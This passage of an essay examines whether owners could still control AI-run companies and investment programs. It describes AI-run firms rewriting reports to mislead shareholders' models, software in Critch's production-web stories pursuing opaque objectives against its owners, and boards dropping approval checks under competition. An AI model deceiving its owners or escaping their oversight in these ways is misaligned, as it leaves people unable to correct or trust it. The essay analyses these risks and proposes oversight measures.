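Companies might also disclose less as investors rely more on AI, as a model in Bertomeu's *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* predicts. In the model, AI reads what companies publish but sometimes makes things up. These errors make it easier for a company to stay silent. They also make investors trust real disclosures less, so companies gain less from publishing them.

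*More Than Human* found some reassuring evidence in earnings calls from 2015 to 2024. AI-written language in the calls was more positive than other language but didn't appear to help managers mislead investors, and the managers with the strongest reasons to mislead tended to use less of it. But those managers were people, and an AI-run company could rewrite a report to suit its shareholders' models far more times than a person would.

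### Whether owners could still protect themselves

A program that earns what its owner asked for is arguably serving that owner. Many savers may want only a good return from their pension and prefer to deal with pollution through elections. That works if governments make companies pay for the harm they do. A fine of $5 a share would turn the chemical company's $1 gain into a $4 loss, and the program that bought the shares would sell them under the same mandate.

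Broccardo and colleagues address cases where governments fail to do this. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make such failures more common, because automated companies could spend their growing profits on influencing policy. A government that relied mainly on taxes from AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its citizens. The defence of return-only mandates therefore depends on a political system that still responds to people.

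Owners can also change the mandate or take their money elsewhere. Broccardo and colleagues argue that moving money between funds is more effective than selling shares, because it makes one fund smaller and another larger instead of just changing relative share prices. But the saver has to learn about the dumping, discover that her fund owns the company, and find a fund with a better policy. That fund then has to vote against the dumping, since avoiding the shares would do little.

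This remedy also requires that people remain the owners and that companies obey them. If every company in the production web served its shareholders, the shareholders could order it to protect the farmland and water, or use their profits to pay for that protection themselves. Competition alone doesn't explain why they can't. In Critch's stories, the companies' real objectives are opaque and come from the software's early training, so part of the problem is that the software doesn't do what its owners want.

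Competition could still make this worse. A board that requires the software to get approval before each big decision may fall behind one that doesn't, so each board has a reason to require fewer checks, even if all of them would prefer more. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems, and how much those systems spend without supervision. Shareholders could use such figures to find out whether their board is still in control before they need it to step in.

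Rival programs may offer more protection against deception. If a company's polished report leads most programs to value its shares at $50, a program that finds hidden debts and values them at $40 can profit by selling first. At least one program has to evaluate the evidence differently from the rest, and it must either own the shares or be able to sell short. The debts also have to become public soon enough for the trade to repay the cost of the research. Even then, the price might not reflect all the bad news if the programs have learned to trade less aggressively, like those in the simulations by Dou and colleagues.

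Rivals do nothing about harm that doesn't reduce the company's profits. A program that detects the waste in the river can gain by selling only if the discovery is likely to lead to a fine, a lawsuit or a boycott. If the program predicts none of these, the company's unusually low costs are a reason to buy more shares.
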